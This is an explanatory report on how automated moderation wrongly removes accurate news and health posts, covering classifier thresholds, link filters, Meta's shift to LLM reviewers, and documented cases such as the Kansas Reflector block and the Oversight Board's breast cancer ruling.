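# Wrongful removal of accurate journalism and health information by automated moderation, and how it is contested

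## What counts as a wrongful removal, and who decides now

Social media companies use software to decide which posts, links and accounts people can see, and it sometimes removes accurate journalism or sound health information. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an early example, an Instagram picture with Portuguese text and eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer. A program trained to find nudity removed the picture, even though the words "Breast Cancer" were at the top and Meta, which owns Instagram, allows uncovered nipples in medical and educational posts.

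### How a post comes down

The program was a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule. A classifier needs a threshold, the score above which the system acts without waiting for a person. Items with low scores stay up, and a platform can send the doubtful ones in between to human reviewers. After the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, took up the breast cancer case, Meta changed Instagram's systems to detect more signs of medical context, including text inside images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed outright. Much of the fix was therefore added human review, and Meta has since begun to replace those reviewers.

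Platforms remove some content without scoring it afresh. They compare new uploads with a matching bank, a store of items they have already judged violating, and remove whatever matches. A mistaken entry therefore repeats the error with every matching upload. A removal can also leave a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards restricting or disabling an account. The Board worries that automation can add strikes quickly enough to disable an account.

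A platform can suppress an item without deleting it. It can demote the item so that fewer people see it in their feeds, put a warning label over it, block links to it, or suspend the account that posted it. It makes sense to count all of these as removals in a broad sense, since each keeps accurate material from people who would otherwise have read and believed it. Labels are the mildest of these measures, and the Board regards them as less intrusive than taking a post down. That is reasonable when the label is right, but a mistaken one gives readers a reason to distrust a sound article.

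Account loss is the harshest penalty, because it removes everything the account has published. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that, according to the organisers, the account was down for about 90 minutes and they could not get back in for several hours. Outside scrutiny of this penalty is recent. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board published its first ruling on permanently disabled accounts only in June 2026.

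### Credible, accurate, permitted

Arguments about moderation tend to confuse whether a source is credible, whether an item is accurate and whether it is permitted, though any one of these can easily be true without the others. A credible source is a publisher or body with a checkable record of accuracy and accountability, such as a news outlet, a medical journal or a health charity. An item is accurate if its content is true, whoever posted it, and permitted if the platform's rules allow it.

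A source's reputation doesn't establish whether a post is accurate, since a reputable newspaper can print a mistake and an anonymous nurse can post correct figures about a hospital. Accuracy also doesn't determine whether a post breaks the rules. An accurate post may break them by giving a private person's home address, and many false posts don't break any.

The errors a platform reports are decisions that misapplied its own rules. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), before an AI system makes live decisions, the company compares its output with the judgements of its most experienced reviewers and checks whether it can tell violating from non-violating content. The truth of the content matters in this test only where a rule mentions it. A false positive here means a decision that treats permitted material as a violation. If a rule forbids a true statement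 and the system removes it, the platform counts the decision as correct.

A newsroom can prove that every word of an article is true and still lose its appeal, because the reviewer has to decide whether the article broke a rule. "Wrongful removal" therefore has to cover both accurate material that the rules permit (false positives) and accurate material that the rules forbid but shouldn't, which a better classifier would still remove.

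### Where the error comes from

The breast cancer removal was a machine error. The rule was sound and had an exception for exactly this kind of post, but the classifier failed to apply it. Machine errors also include ordinary software bugs. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The remedy for a machine error is to restore the material and then change the model, its threshold or how doubtful items reach a reviewer.

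Human moderators also make mistakes, and their working conditions make this likely. According to earlier research summarised in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), the contractors who do most of this work review hundreds of items a day, decide in seconds, and must remember complicated rules that keep changing. A second review by someone with more time may be enough to correct such mistakes.

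A removal can also be wrongful because of the rule itself, even when the rule is applied correctly. If Meta's nudity policy had no medical exception, the classifier would have removed the same picture and a careful human reviewer would have upheld the removal, and both would have applied the rule correctly. An appeal on the facts would fail, and only a change of policy could help. National law can have the same effect. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram because they violated local law, though they broke none of Meta's own standards. Some of these restrictions were automatic geoblocks, which hide an item within one country. It is unknown how many of the restricted items were accurate, but Meta's rules already allowed them, so a finding that they complied with those rules would not restore them.

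These origins can be hard to separate in practice. Meta trained its newer models partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, so the models can repeat reviewers' habitual mistakes. The affected person also depends on the platform to explain what went wrong. On the day of the No Kings suspension, a Meta vice president attributed it to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Wallace reports, he said instead that Meta's security systems had detected a tool built on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. Both explanations involve a machine fault, but not the same one, and the coalition could not have checked either by rereading its own posts.

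### Why an accurate classifier can still be wrong half the time

Moderation errors can be measured by the false positive rate, which is the share of all permitted items that the system wrongly acts on, or by precision, which is the share of removals that were correct under the platform's own rules. The two measures sound alike but can give very different impressions.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, and 1% of them break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones, and the system removes whatever is flagged. It therefore removes 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 9,000 divided by 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the removed posts should have stayed up, even though the classifier is right about 99% of permitted posts, because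 violations have a low base rate, with 99 permitted posts for every violating one.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of permitted posts wrongly flagged but lets more violating posts through. Suppose the classifier then catches only 70% of violating posts but flags just 0.1% of permitted ones. The table shows the result, along with the result at the original threshold if violations are ten times rarer. All the figures are invented.

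| Setting | Violating posts removed | Permitted posts removed | Violating posts left up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 1% violating | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Higher threshold, 1% violating | 7,000 | 990 | 3,000 | 88% |
| Original threshold, 0.1% violating | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |

The higher threshold removes 8,910 fewer permitted posts but leaves up 2,000 more violating ones. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for mild insults, but it may not be for recruitment by a terrorist group. No threshold is neutral, because a platform that picks one is deciding how many accurate posts it will remove for each harmful one it catches.

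The last row is more realistic than the first two. Meta estimated the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025, and of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%. (Meta weights prevalence by views, so these figures are only a rough guide to the share of posts.) But a false positive rate of 1% is much higher than Meta's figures imply. For the third quarter of 2025, the company put its precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Global Dating Insights. At 90% precision, the classifier in the first row of the table would make only 1,000 wrong removals alongside its 9,000 correct ones, a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

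High average precision can still hide poor precision for journalists and health publishers. If only one of 10,000 posts from medical journals and established newsrooms breaks a rule, even a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag about ten posts and correctly flag at most one. Precision for this group is then below 10%, even if the platform accurately reports 90% overall. The false positive rate for these sources is also likely to be higher than average, because reporting on a massacre can resemble the perpetrators' propaganda and breast examination guides show nipples.

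Some evidence suggests that a platform can make fewer enforcement mistakes without leaving up noticeably more violating content. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its proactive enforcement to illegal and high-severity violations and began to rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States afterward, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most problem areas. The measurements are Meta's own, and a company that removes less will almost automatically make fewer wrongful removals. Still, if prevalence did hold steady, much of the earlier enforcement did little to reduce violating content.

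### Who decides in 2026

The Oversight Board notes that automated systems already make most moderation decisions. People have handled the rest, which consists of doubtful items, many user reports, and appeals. During 2026, Meta began giving much of this work to LLM reviewers, which are large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that apply the written rules in place of human moderators.

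According to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, Meta wrote in May 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, and that it was using them to clear posts it was "highly confident" broke no rule. This was a safe place to start for accurate material, because a post that a model wrongly clears stays up.

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) went further. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* the company announced that it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the tools under test as built on large language models, and named Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied human moderators. Meta attached a condition: each system would take over only once it had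 consistently outperformed the existing methods. People would keep the most critical decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account. (The same announcement launched a chatbot that helps users find out why a post came down and how to appeal.)

Meta's early published results were good. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Other systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. None of these tests covered news reporting or health information. Identifying a fake shop or a celebrity impersonator is also easier than deciding whether a video of a bombing is journalism.

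Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported a pace that seems faster than "the next few years". By June 2026, according to Wallace's account of the report, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some violation categories by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter and that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025, but the other accounts date it to 2026.

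Half of review requests is much less than half of all decisions, because most items never reach a reviewer. But review is where people used to catch the classifier's mistakes. Instagram sent 2,500 extra items to human reviewers in early 2023, and similar items today may well go to a language model instead.

Meta defends the change on quality grounds, telling the *Financial Times* that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Even if both figures are right, they could be a poor measure of wrongful removals, because the error figure may combine permitted posts taken down with violating posts left up. If human reviewers on the invented platform had produced the first row of the table, they would have made 10,900 errors, made up of 9,900 wrong removals and 1,000 misses. A model that caught 10% more violations would miss only 100. If it also made 13%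 fewer errors in total, it would make 9,483, of which 9,383 would be wrong removals, about 5% fewer than the human reviewers made. If Meta's 13% refers to wrongful removals alone, the improvement is the full 13%. Judging whether accurate posts are safer requires knowing which errors the 13% covers, and for which rules.

Some of Meta's own staff told the newspaper that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, heise online reports. Meta rejects the criticism and disputes that money is the motive, though the paper's informants expect savings of billions of dollars a year. The staff are unnamed and their warnings include no error counts, so the warnings can't show that the models are worse than the reviewers they replaced. They do give some reason for caution about the 13% figure, because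 it comes from Meta's own tests and the complaint is partly about Meta's measurements. Meta has also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark model, and results from one model may not hold for another.

Platforms bring human reviewers back when the stakes are high enough. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his reach, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors. It gave the court a list of 17 measures, one of which was that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Few newspapers or health charities could get a similar commitment.

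Detailed figures of this kind concern Meta, but the trend extends to other platforms. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms were relying more on crowdsourced and automated systems and less on human oversight, and disclosing little about how they test those systems, according to Wallace. X, formerly Twitter, had made cuts earlier. Elon Musk halved its workforce after buying the company in October 2022, and the trust and safety team lost nearly a third of its staff, as Blackwell recounts.

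## How automated systems come to remove accurate news reporting

Software may remove an accurate news report because of its web address, a violent phrase in a quotation, or unusual activity on the account. The publisher needs to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. A security scan of the website, for example, won't help if a classifier mislabeled a video as a threat. The symptoms usually give some indication of the cause.

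| What the publisher notices | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Nobody can share any link to the site, and old posts containing links vanish | Link or spam filter |
| One post disappears, and the notice cites hate speech, violence or extremism | Classifier that missed the context |
| The whole account disappears, and the platform names no offending post | System that looks for fake or automated accounts |
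| The notice cites a copyright claim or someone else's complaint | False complaint |

### Link and spam filters

Platforms block links automatically because scammers post enormous numbers of them and a phishing page can do harm within minutes. A link filter combines many weak signals, none of which has to look suspicious alone. Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate*, which defends such filters, suggests a few: how many links there are, when and how people shared the page, and whether the site has a security weakness. Filters can mistake news for spam because a big story leads thousands of people to post the same address within a few hours, and a spam campaign produces a similar pattern.

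On Tuesday 17 March 2020, Facebook and Instagram users complained that the platforms were rejecting ordinary news links. *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam* (Paul, 2020) reports that users were told that articles from Axios and The Atlantic had violated the company's guidelines. One woman who tried to add a Vox article about the coronavirus to her Instagram profile got the message "link is not allowed". Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, blamed a bug in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites. He said the bug had affected posts on every topic and that Facebook had restored them all. InsideHook's *Facebook Was Marking News Articles About Coronavirus as Spam* reports that he had declared the problem solved by 9:30 that evening, so it seems to have lasted only hours.

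Another possible explanation was reduced human review. A day earlier, Facebook had announced that it was sending its contract reviewers home and warned that relying more on automated detection might produce more mistakes. Alex Stamos, the company's former chief security officer, asked whether machine learning was already "going nuts with less human oversight", according to the security company Sophos. Rosen denied any connection. The spam notices do suggest a fault in a link filter, as he said, and such filters don't normally wait for a reviewer. But the notices don't show whether a full staff would have noticed the fault sooner, and Sophos's account includes no explanation from Facebook of what triggered it.

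The blocking of the *Kansas Reflector*, a non-profit site that covers state politics, is much better documented. The newsroom kept a timeline, and two other sites in effect tested the filter.

Shortly after 8 a.m. on Thursday 4 April 2024, the Kansas Reflector tried to post a link to a column in which Dave Kendall, a documentary filmmaker, criticised Facebook and described his attempts to promote a film on climate change. Facebook rejected the link at least twice, so the staff posted a link to their home page instead. Within half an hour, every Facebook post that linked to the site was gone, according to the Reflector's *‘Facebook has nuked our page’*. The removal covered four years of work, some 6,000 articles, and included readers' own posts and comments. Threads also removed the links, Messenger wouldn't send them, and Instagram refused new posts from the Reflector because its profile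 contained the site's address.

Most of the links came back about seven hours later, but Kendall's column stayed blocked. On Friday Marisa Kabas, an independent journalist, republished it on her own site, The Handbasket. News From The States, which collects work from the Reflector and its sister newsrooms, also carried it. Facebook rejected the Reflector's attempts to post links to both copies. Sherman Smith, the Reflector's editor-in-chief, reports that minutes later Facebook removed every post linking to anything on either site. He says these blocks lasted about three hours. Morrow's *Meta is accused of censoring a non-profit newspaper and an independent journalist* reports that Kabas said hers lasted about two. By Friday night people could share the column.

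Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised and called it a mistaken security issue. "It was not this particular story," he told Smith. "It was at the domain level." Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, guessed that the cause was a bug in the "share scraper" or a safety measure that had caught the domain by accident. Stone said there would be no further explanation, and that Facebook wouldn't tell the affected users that its security warnings had been wrong.

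Stone's account is hard to reconcile with Friday's events. If the fault lay only with the Reflector's domain, the column should have worked again once the domain did, and copies on other domains should never have been blocked. Something in the column itself, such as its wording, its structure or a link, very probably triggered the block. After consulting technology experts, the Reflector concluded, in a follow-up that Techdirt quotes, that Facebook's AI had misclassified the article as a security risk and then blocked the domains of sites that published it. Its parent organisation, States Newsroom, reached the same conclusion in an internal review. A filter might be designed to work this way, since scammers often move a blocked page to a new address. Journalists who republish a suppressed column are doing much the same thing, so a newsroom that asks a partner to host a blocked article may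 get the partner's site blocked as well.

The notices were little help in diagnosing this. The Marion County Record's *News site blocked; others threatened* (2024) reports that users who had shared Reflector links were told variously that the articles contained "dangerous misinformation", broke community standards or posed a cybersecurity risk. MRC Free Speech America's *Kansas Reflector*, an entry in the campaign group's database, records another user who was told that the column's link looked like spam. The scope of the block was a better clue. When unconnected users can't share anything from a site, old or new, the cause is almost certainly a link filter, whatever reason the notice gives.

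Facebook supplied only 2% to 3% of the Reflector's traffic, so the false warnings mattered more than the lost visits. Three days later a staff member was still assuring readers that the site had not been hacked, and the *Kansas City Star* announced that it wouldn't post its own editorial about the affair on Facebook, "just to be safe".

### Lost context

A content classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as violating, and it gives high scores to new items that resemble them. Reporting often resembles them, as when a court report quotes a threat. Such material is acceptable because of its purpose, but a classifier that scores the passage alone may miss the evidence of that purpose, which can be in the headline, the next paragraph, or the reader's knowledge of who published it.

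In the days before Independence Day in 2018, the Liberty County *Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, posted the text of the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in 12 parts. Facebook blocked one of them as hate speech, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Facebook Reportedly Apologizes After Flagging the Declaration of Independence as Hate Speech*. That part covered paragraphs 27 to 31, which contain the phrase "merciless Indian savages". Facebook apologised and restored the post on 3 July, reports Newcomb, in *Facebook flagged Declaration of Independence post as hate speech*. PolitiFact says Facebook restored the post a day after removing it.

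This was probably a machine error, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. The newspaper blamed Facebook's algorithms. Facebook's spokesperson told reporters only that the company processed millions of reports a week and sometimes got things wrong, which does not rule out a human reviewer. The phrase is a slur against Native Americans, and the *Vindicator*'s managing editor, Casey Stinnett, conceded that much in the passage could seem hateful out of context. A hurried person who saw only those five paragraphs might have removed them too. In a case like this, an appeal should identify the source and link to the other 11 parts, because the first decision was made without that context.

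In 2026, TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. The notice cited "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok attributed the detection to automated systems, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). TikTok rejected an appeal and lifted the strike only after Full Fact had completed a quiz on the guidelines. Full Fact published its complaint on 2 April, and by 7 April TikTok had reinstated the video and acknowledged a moderation error.

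Full Fact suspects that the software reacted to keywords or themes, which is plausible but only a guess. It also notes TikTok's claim to remove 99.3% of violating content, but that figure doesn't measure how many videos are wrongly removed.

In the United States, TikTok told Off The Press, an independent news outlet with nearly 40,000 followers, that it had permanently banned the outlet's account. TikTok had flagged two videos of lawmakers paying tribute to the activist Charlie Kirk after his assassination. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that TikTok later restored the account but flagged a third video. If a classifier was responsible, it may have misclassified coverage of a killing as approval of it. Moderation can also miss the context of a picture, as it did with one published by Guardian Australia.

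Large language models could reduce this kind of mistake. A model trained on many copies of the Declaration of Independence is unlikely to mistake it for a new attack on Native Americans, and it can consider a caption alongside a video if the platform supplies both. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the *New York Times* raised five banned accounts with Meta in July 2026, a spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all of them. Even if that is right, those tools could still delete people's accounts. Better language comprehension also doesn't help publishers when a moderation system acts without considering their words.

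### Suspicious behaviour

Platforms look for fake accounts partly by their behavior, such as how often they post, how quickly they load other people's pages, and which people and devices control them. Ordinary newsroom habits can resemble the behavior of fake accounts. Several editors may run one page from different places. They post in bursts when news breaks, and may use software to schedule posts or monitor what others publish.

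In October 2024 Meta removed the Facebook page of the *Romanian Tribune*, a Christian newspaper for Romanian emigrants, for about six months. The page had about 6,100 followers. Meta's systems had flagged its administrators for "inauthentic behavior", which roughly means misleading people about who runs an account. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the suspension came without warning and the page showed no rule violations. The editors appealed several times, until the appeal button disappeared. Meta restored the page after the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, sent a letter on 14 April 2025 alleging breach of contract.

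Much of this account comes from the newspaper's lawyers, as reported by a conservative newswire, but Meta confirmed the central point, saying it had removed the page because of a "technical error, unrelated to any content issues". The lawyers suspected hostility to the paper's views and pointed to earlier removals of posts about COVID-19 and a Romanian referendum on marriage. Those removals are weak evidence about this one, since the flag concerned the people running the page. Meta did not explain in its statement what made them look inauthentic. One possible trigger is staff logging in from two countries, which a newspaper for emigrants may well have, but this is speculation. The editors had no better information when they were trying to appeal.

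An account holder can learn little about a suspension even when the platform gives a cause. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that Instagram took down the account of No Kings, a protest campaign rather than a news outlet, at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October 2026, and that the group couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. When Stone blamed a high rate of activity that evening, the group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, while livestreaming to thousands of people.

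Anyone could check that explanation, at least partly, by counting the public posts. Stone's second explanation, the Claude-based tool, concerned reading rather than posting, and he said the rate of reading had risen about fourfold in bursts. Nobody outside Meta can count page views, so this explanation is harder to test than the one it replaced. An organisation that accepts the first explanation will post less often, while one that accepts the second will look for a connected tool and switch it off. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error either way.

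Identity checks can also work against well-known reporters, since famous people attract imitators. In January 2026 Bisan Owda, a journalist in Gaza with 1.4 million TikTok followers, announced that the platform had deleted her account. TikTok said it had temporarily restricted the account in September 2025, after reports of a possible impersonation risk, and had since reinstated it, according to The New Arab's *TikTok 'bans' Gaza journalist Bisan Owda account with 1.4 million followers* (2026). Owda linked the loss to TikTok's new American ownership and to remarks by Israel's prime minister. She regained access within hours of her announcement. But people had to type her full username to find the account, and TikTok told her that many of her posts were "ineligible for recommendation", according to Dawn's *Award-winning Palestinian journalist Bisan Owda’s TikTok account restored after reported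 ban* (2026). Neither Owda's statements nor TikTok's establish whether software or a person imposed the restriction.

### False complaints

Sometimes a platform's systems work as intended but someone abuses them. In late July 2026 YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, an investigative outlet in Georgia, after copyright complaints against three videos. One of them showed a collection of Hermès handbags belonging to a politician's wife. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists that includes Monitori, describes in *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) how a reporter posed as a customer and wrote to the address on one of the complaints. The man who answered charged $3,000 to $5,000 to have a channel removed. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video.

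YouTube restored the channel. Within days of the YouTube removal, Facebook took down Monitori's page over another bogus claim, and restored it after Monitori objected. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, temporarily lost its Instagram page in the same way. Alberto Fittarelli, who studies disinformation at Citizen Lab in Toronto, blames review systems that accept a claim on superficial evidence and leave the victim to disprove it. Whether a program or a person accepted each claim, the problem is the procedure, which a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix. The remedy is to contest the claim itself with proof of who made the pictures, because arguing that the journalism serves the public interest wouldn't answer the claim.

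A large number of complaints can also trigger removal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* summarises a March 2026 Inform Africa article alleging that organised groups were mass-reporting Ethiopian TikTok creators to trigger automated removals. These were individual creators rather than newsrooms, and the allegation rests on their accounts of sudden suspensions.

### Less-resourced languages

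Poor performance in a particular language shows up as more of the other failures, especially the loss of context. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and a platform is likely to have far more of them in English than in Somali or Amharic. With fewer examples, a model is worse at telling violating posts from permitted ones, so the platform must either miss more violations in that language or lower the threshold and remove more legitimate posts. A lack of local knowledge can cause further errors, as when Meta's enforcement confused the Oromo Liberation Front, an Ethiopian political organisation, with a banned group.

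A platform can avoid training a separate model by translating posts into English first, but translation mistakes can then cause classification mistakes. Wallace reports that Lula's campaign, in its dispute with Meta during Brazil's election, also complained that the company's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" into "Flávio future president!!". The Portuguese means "future prisoner", and the error occurred even though there is plenty of Portuguese text to train translation systems on. A moderation system working from that translation would be judging the opposite of what the commenter wrote.

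Like errors against newsrooms, errors in smaller languages can disappear inside a platform's overall figures. Suppose that 95% of removals are of English posts and 90% of those are correct, while the other 5% are of Amharic posts and only half of those are correct. Overall precision is then 88%. A reader of the company's report would see a figure two points below the English one, and Amharic news sites would be losing an appeal-worthy post with every second removal. (The numbers are invented.)

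Moderation data can be heavily skewed towards one language. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used the public moderation log of Bluesky, a smaller social network, to collect 10.6 million labels that its default service applied to posts during 2025. These labels can hide a post, put a warning over it or merely tag it. English accounted for 49% of the posts labelled as self-harm and 97% of those labelled as rude. Even if every "rude" label on a post in another language were wrong, the label's overall precision could still be as high as 97%.

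The Oversight Board's October statement reasonably called for automated tools that take language and political context into account, but it gave no error rates, and the Brazilian mistranslation is a single example. Neither shows how many more permitted posts a platform removes in one language than in another. To measure that, fluent speakers would need to judge a separate random sample of decisions for each language, including posts that the system left alone.

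### Error or intent

A block that follows a critical article is poor evidence that anyone ordered it. Publishers often suspect censorship, and the timing can make the suspicion look reasonable, but Techdirt thinks it is usually mistaken. Any filter facing abuse on a huge scale will block some legitimate sites, even with a tiny error rate, and a stricter filter may still be preferable to letting more phishing and malware through. Microsoft's Bing and the search engine DuckDuckGo once dropped all of Techdirt's own links for about five months, and neither company would comment.

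In the Reflector's case, the public evidence suggests automated filtering rather than deliberate suppression of criticism. Facebook didn't block Kabas's site on Thursday, when she reported on the company's conduct, but did on Friday, after she republished Kendall's column. If Meta had been suppressing criticism, her own report and CNN's would have been obvious targets. Instead, the filter blocked sites that carried the column. Clay Wirestone, the Reflector's opinion editor, also thought it unlikely that the column's contents had provoked the block, though he said Meta had left him unable to know. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Did Not Censor a Critical Column, but It Still Erred* endorses Blake Reid's harsher view that the real scandal is Meta running a service so large that it can't coherently explain how it works.

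Techdirt is less persuasive when it treats the missing explanation as more or less inevitable. Meta managed to lift the blocks, so it could presumably see which system had acted, on which address, and what that system went on to block. With that information, the Reflector would have known whether to examine its website or its column, even though it may well be true that no engineer could say which of many weighted signals pushed Kendall's column over the threshold. In the No Kings case, Meta cited a specific behaviour and a fourfold increase within a day, so its logs evidently contain some detail about what triggers its systems.

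Automated systems will inevitably make some errors, but platforms can prevent some of the consequences. A bad score for one column took down links to 6,000 other articles. A platform can use a sensitive filter for new pages and still require stronger evidence before it blocks a domain with years of harmless history.

The trade-off that Techdirt describes is real for any given filter, but a filter that misses many violations can still flag legitimate posts. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In another 1,000 posts chosen at random, they found about four and a half times as much harmful content as the service had. By their judgement, the service missed most of the harmful content and mislabelled about one in six of the posts it labelled. Their judgement isn't Bluesky's, and most of the labels concerned sexual material,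 so the result is limited evidence about news in particular. But it shows that a better system could reduce both missed violations and wrongful labels.

Bias is harder to rule out across many cases than in one. Legum lists several recent "errors" by Meta that hit critics of President Trump, among them Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. The list suggests bias, but it includes only errors that hurt one side. Meta's mistakes also affected the *Romanian Tribune*, whose lawyers are conservative, for half a year. Legum also notes that in October 2025 Meta removed a page about immigration raids in Chicago at the Justice Department's request, which is stronger evidence because the removal was deliberate. When Legum asked whether the Trump administration had been in touch about No Kings, Meta didn't answer and referred him to Stone's second explanation.

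A comparison between similar accounts is better evidence than a list. Brazil's electoral prosecutors made such a comparison when they argued that Meta's errors had varied by candidate, which would be surprising if a general technical fault had caused them. According to Wallace, the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions his opponent's did not. But a technical fault can affect one campaign more than another without anyone intending it, for instance if that campaign buys more advertising or posts more often. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally, and the opponent's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. In early November, the court had still not decided whether to fine the company.

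## How automated systems come to remove accurate health information

The link-filter bug of March 2020 blocked articles about the coronavirus along with posts on every other topic. Most wrongful removals of health information have more to do with the subject, because explaining it accurately can require words or images that also appear in prohibited content. A guide to the signs of breast cancer has to show breasts. An explanation of abortion pills has to name the drugs, and it is more useful if it also tells people where to get them, as a dealer's advertisement would. Advice on preventing self-harm or eating disorders has to mention the behavior. Someone who corrects a false claim about vaccines usually repeats it first, so the correction contains many of the words that a classifier has learned to associate with the falsehood.

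Platforms know about these resemblances and write exceptions into their rules for education, medicine and awareness campaigns. The exceptions depend on a post's purpose, which software can miss in health posts as easily as in news reports. In most documented cases, the rule allowed the post, but software, a reviewer or both failed to apply the exception. A few disputes, mainly from the pandemic, were about whether the information was accurate or misleading, and appeals in those disputes need different arguments.

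### The breast cancer post

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture about breast cancer on Instagram for Pink October, an annual awareness campaign. Five of its eight photographs included uncovered nipples, and Instagram's nudity classifier removed the post. The user appealed to Facebook, as Meta was then called. The company was short of reviewers because of the pandemic and had said that not every appeal would reach a person. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of its mistake only when the Board took up the case. It restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign ended.

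Facebook publicly welcomed the Board's review, but in its filings it asked the Board to drop the case. The Board hears disputes between users and the company, and Facebook argued that the case was moot because both sides now agreed that the post should stay up. It also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had made the decision.

The Board decided the case anyway. It read its charter as requiring a disagreement between the user and Facebook only when the user runs out of internal appeals. Otherwise, Facebook could escape review of any mistake by correcting it once the Board had picked the case. Restoring the post in December also couldn't make up for its absence in October. A ruling could also help other people, because Facebook had promised to act on identical posts in similar contexts where it had the capacity. Facebook's *Oversight Board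 Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) repeats that promise.

Everyone agreed about the outcome, so a ruling on that alone would have taught little. The Board was right to also ask how the post was removed, and it established that automated systems had detected and removed the post without human involvement.

It also found a problem with the published rules. Instagram told the user that the post had broken its Community Guidelines, which allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. That exception was in Facebook's Community Standards, which took precedence on Instagram, though Instagram hadn't told its users so. Someone who read the Community Guidelines carefully could have concluded that the removal was correct. People contesting the removal of a health post may therefore find the exception they need only in the longest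 version of the rule.

The Board overturned the removal on 28 January 2021, and Facebook responded to its recommendations on 25 February, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. One recommendation was to get better at detecting text on images, and Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* dates the resulting change to July 2021. The change helped send 2,500 items to human reviewers in early 2023, though the reviewers may have removed some of them.

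The Oversight Board also recommended that users be able to appeal to a human when software removes a post for nudity. Meta assessed whether this was feasible and declined, as the Board noted in a later ruling on breast cancer awareness. Meta improved the software but did not guarantee that a person would check its mistakes. The Board was still examining such posts from Breast Cancer Awareness Month in 2024, including 15 in one decision, and still pressing Meta to carry out its earlier recommendations.

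### Eating disorders and anatomy

Human reviewers don't always correct the mistakes of automated systems. The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) concerns two Americans who posted sets of pictures on Instagram during Eating Disorders Awareness Week, one in 2023 and the other in 2025. Meta forbids the promotion of eating disorders but allows people to share their experiences and raise awareness. In both cases, software flagged the post and a person wrongly decided that it broke the rule.

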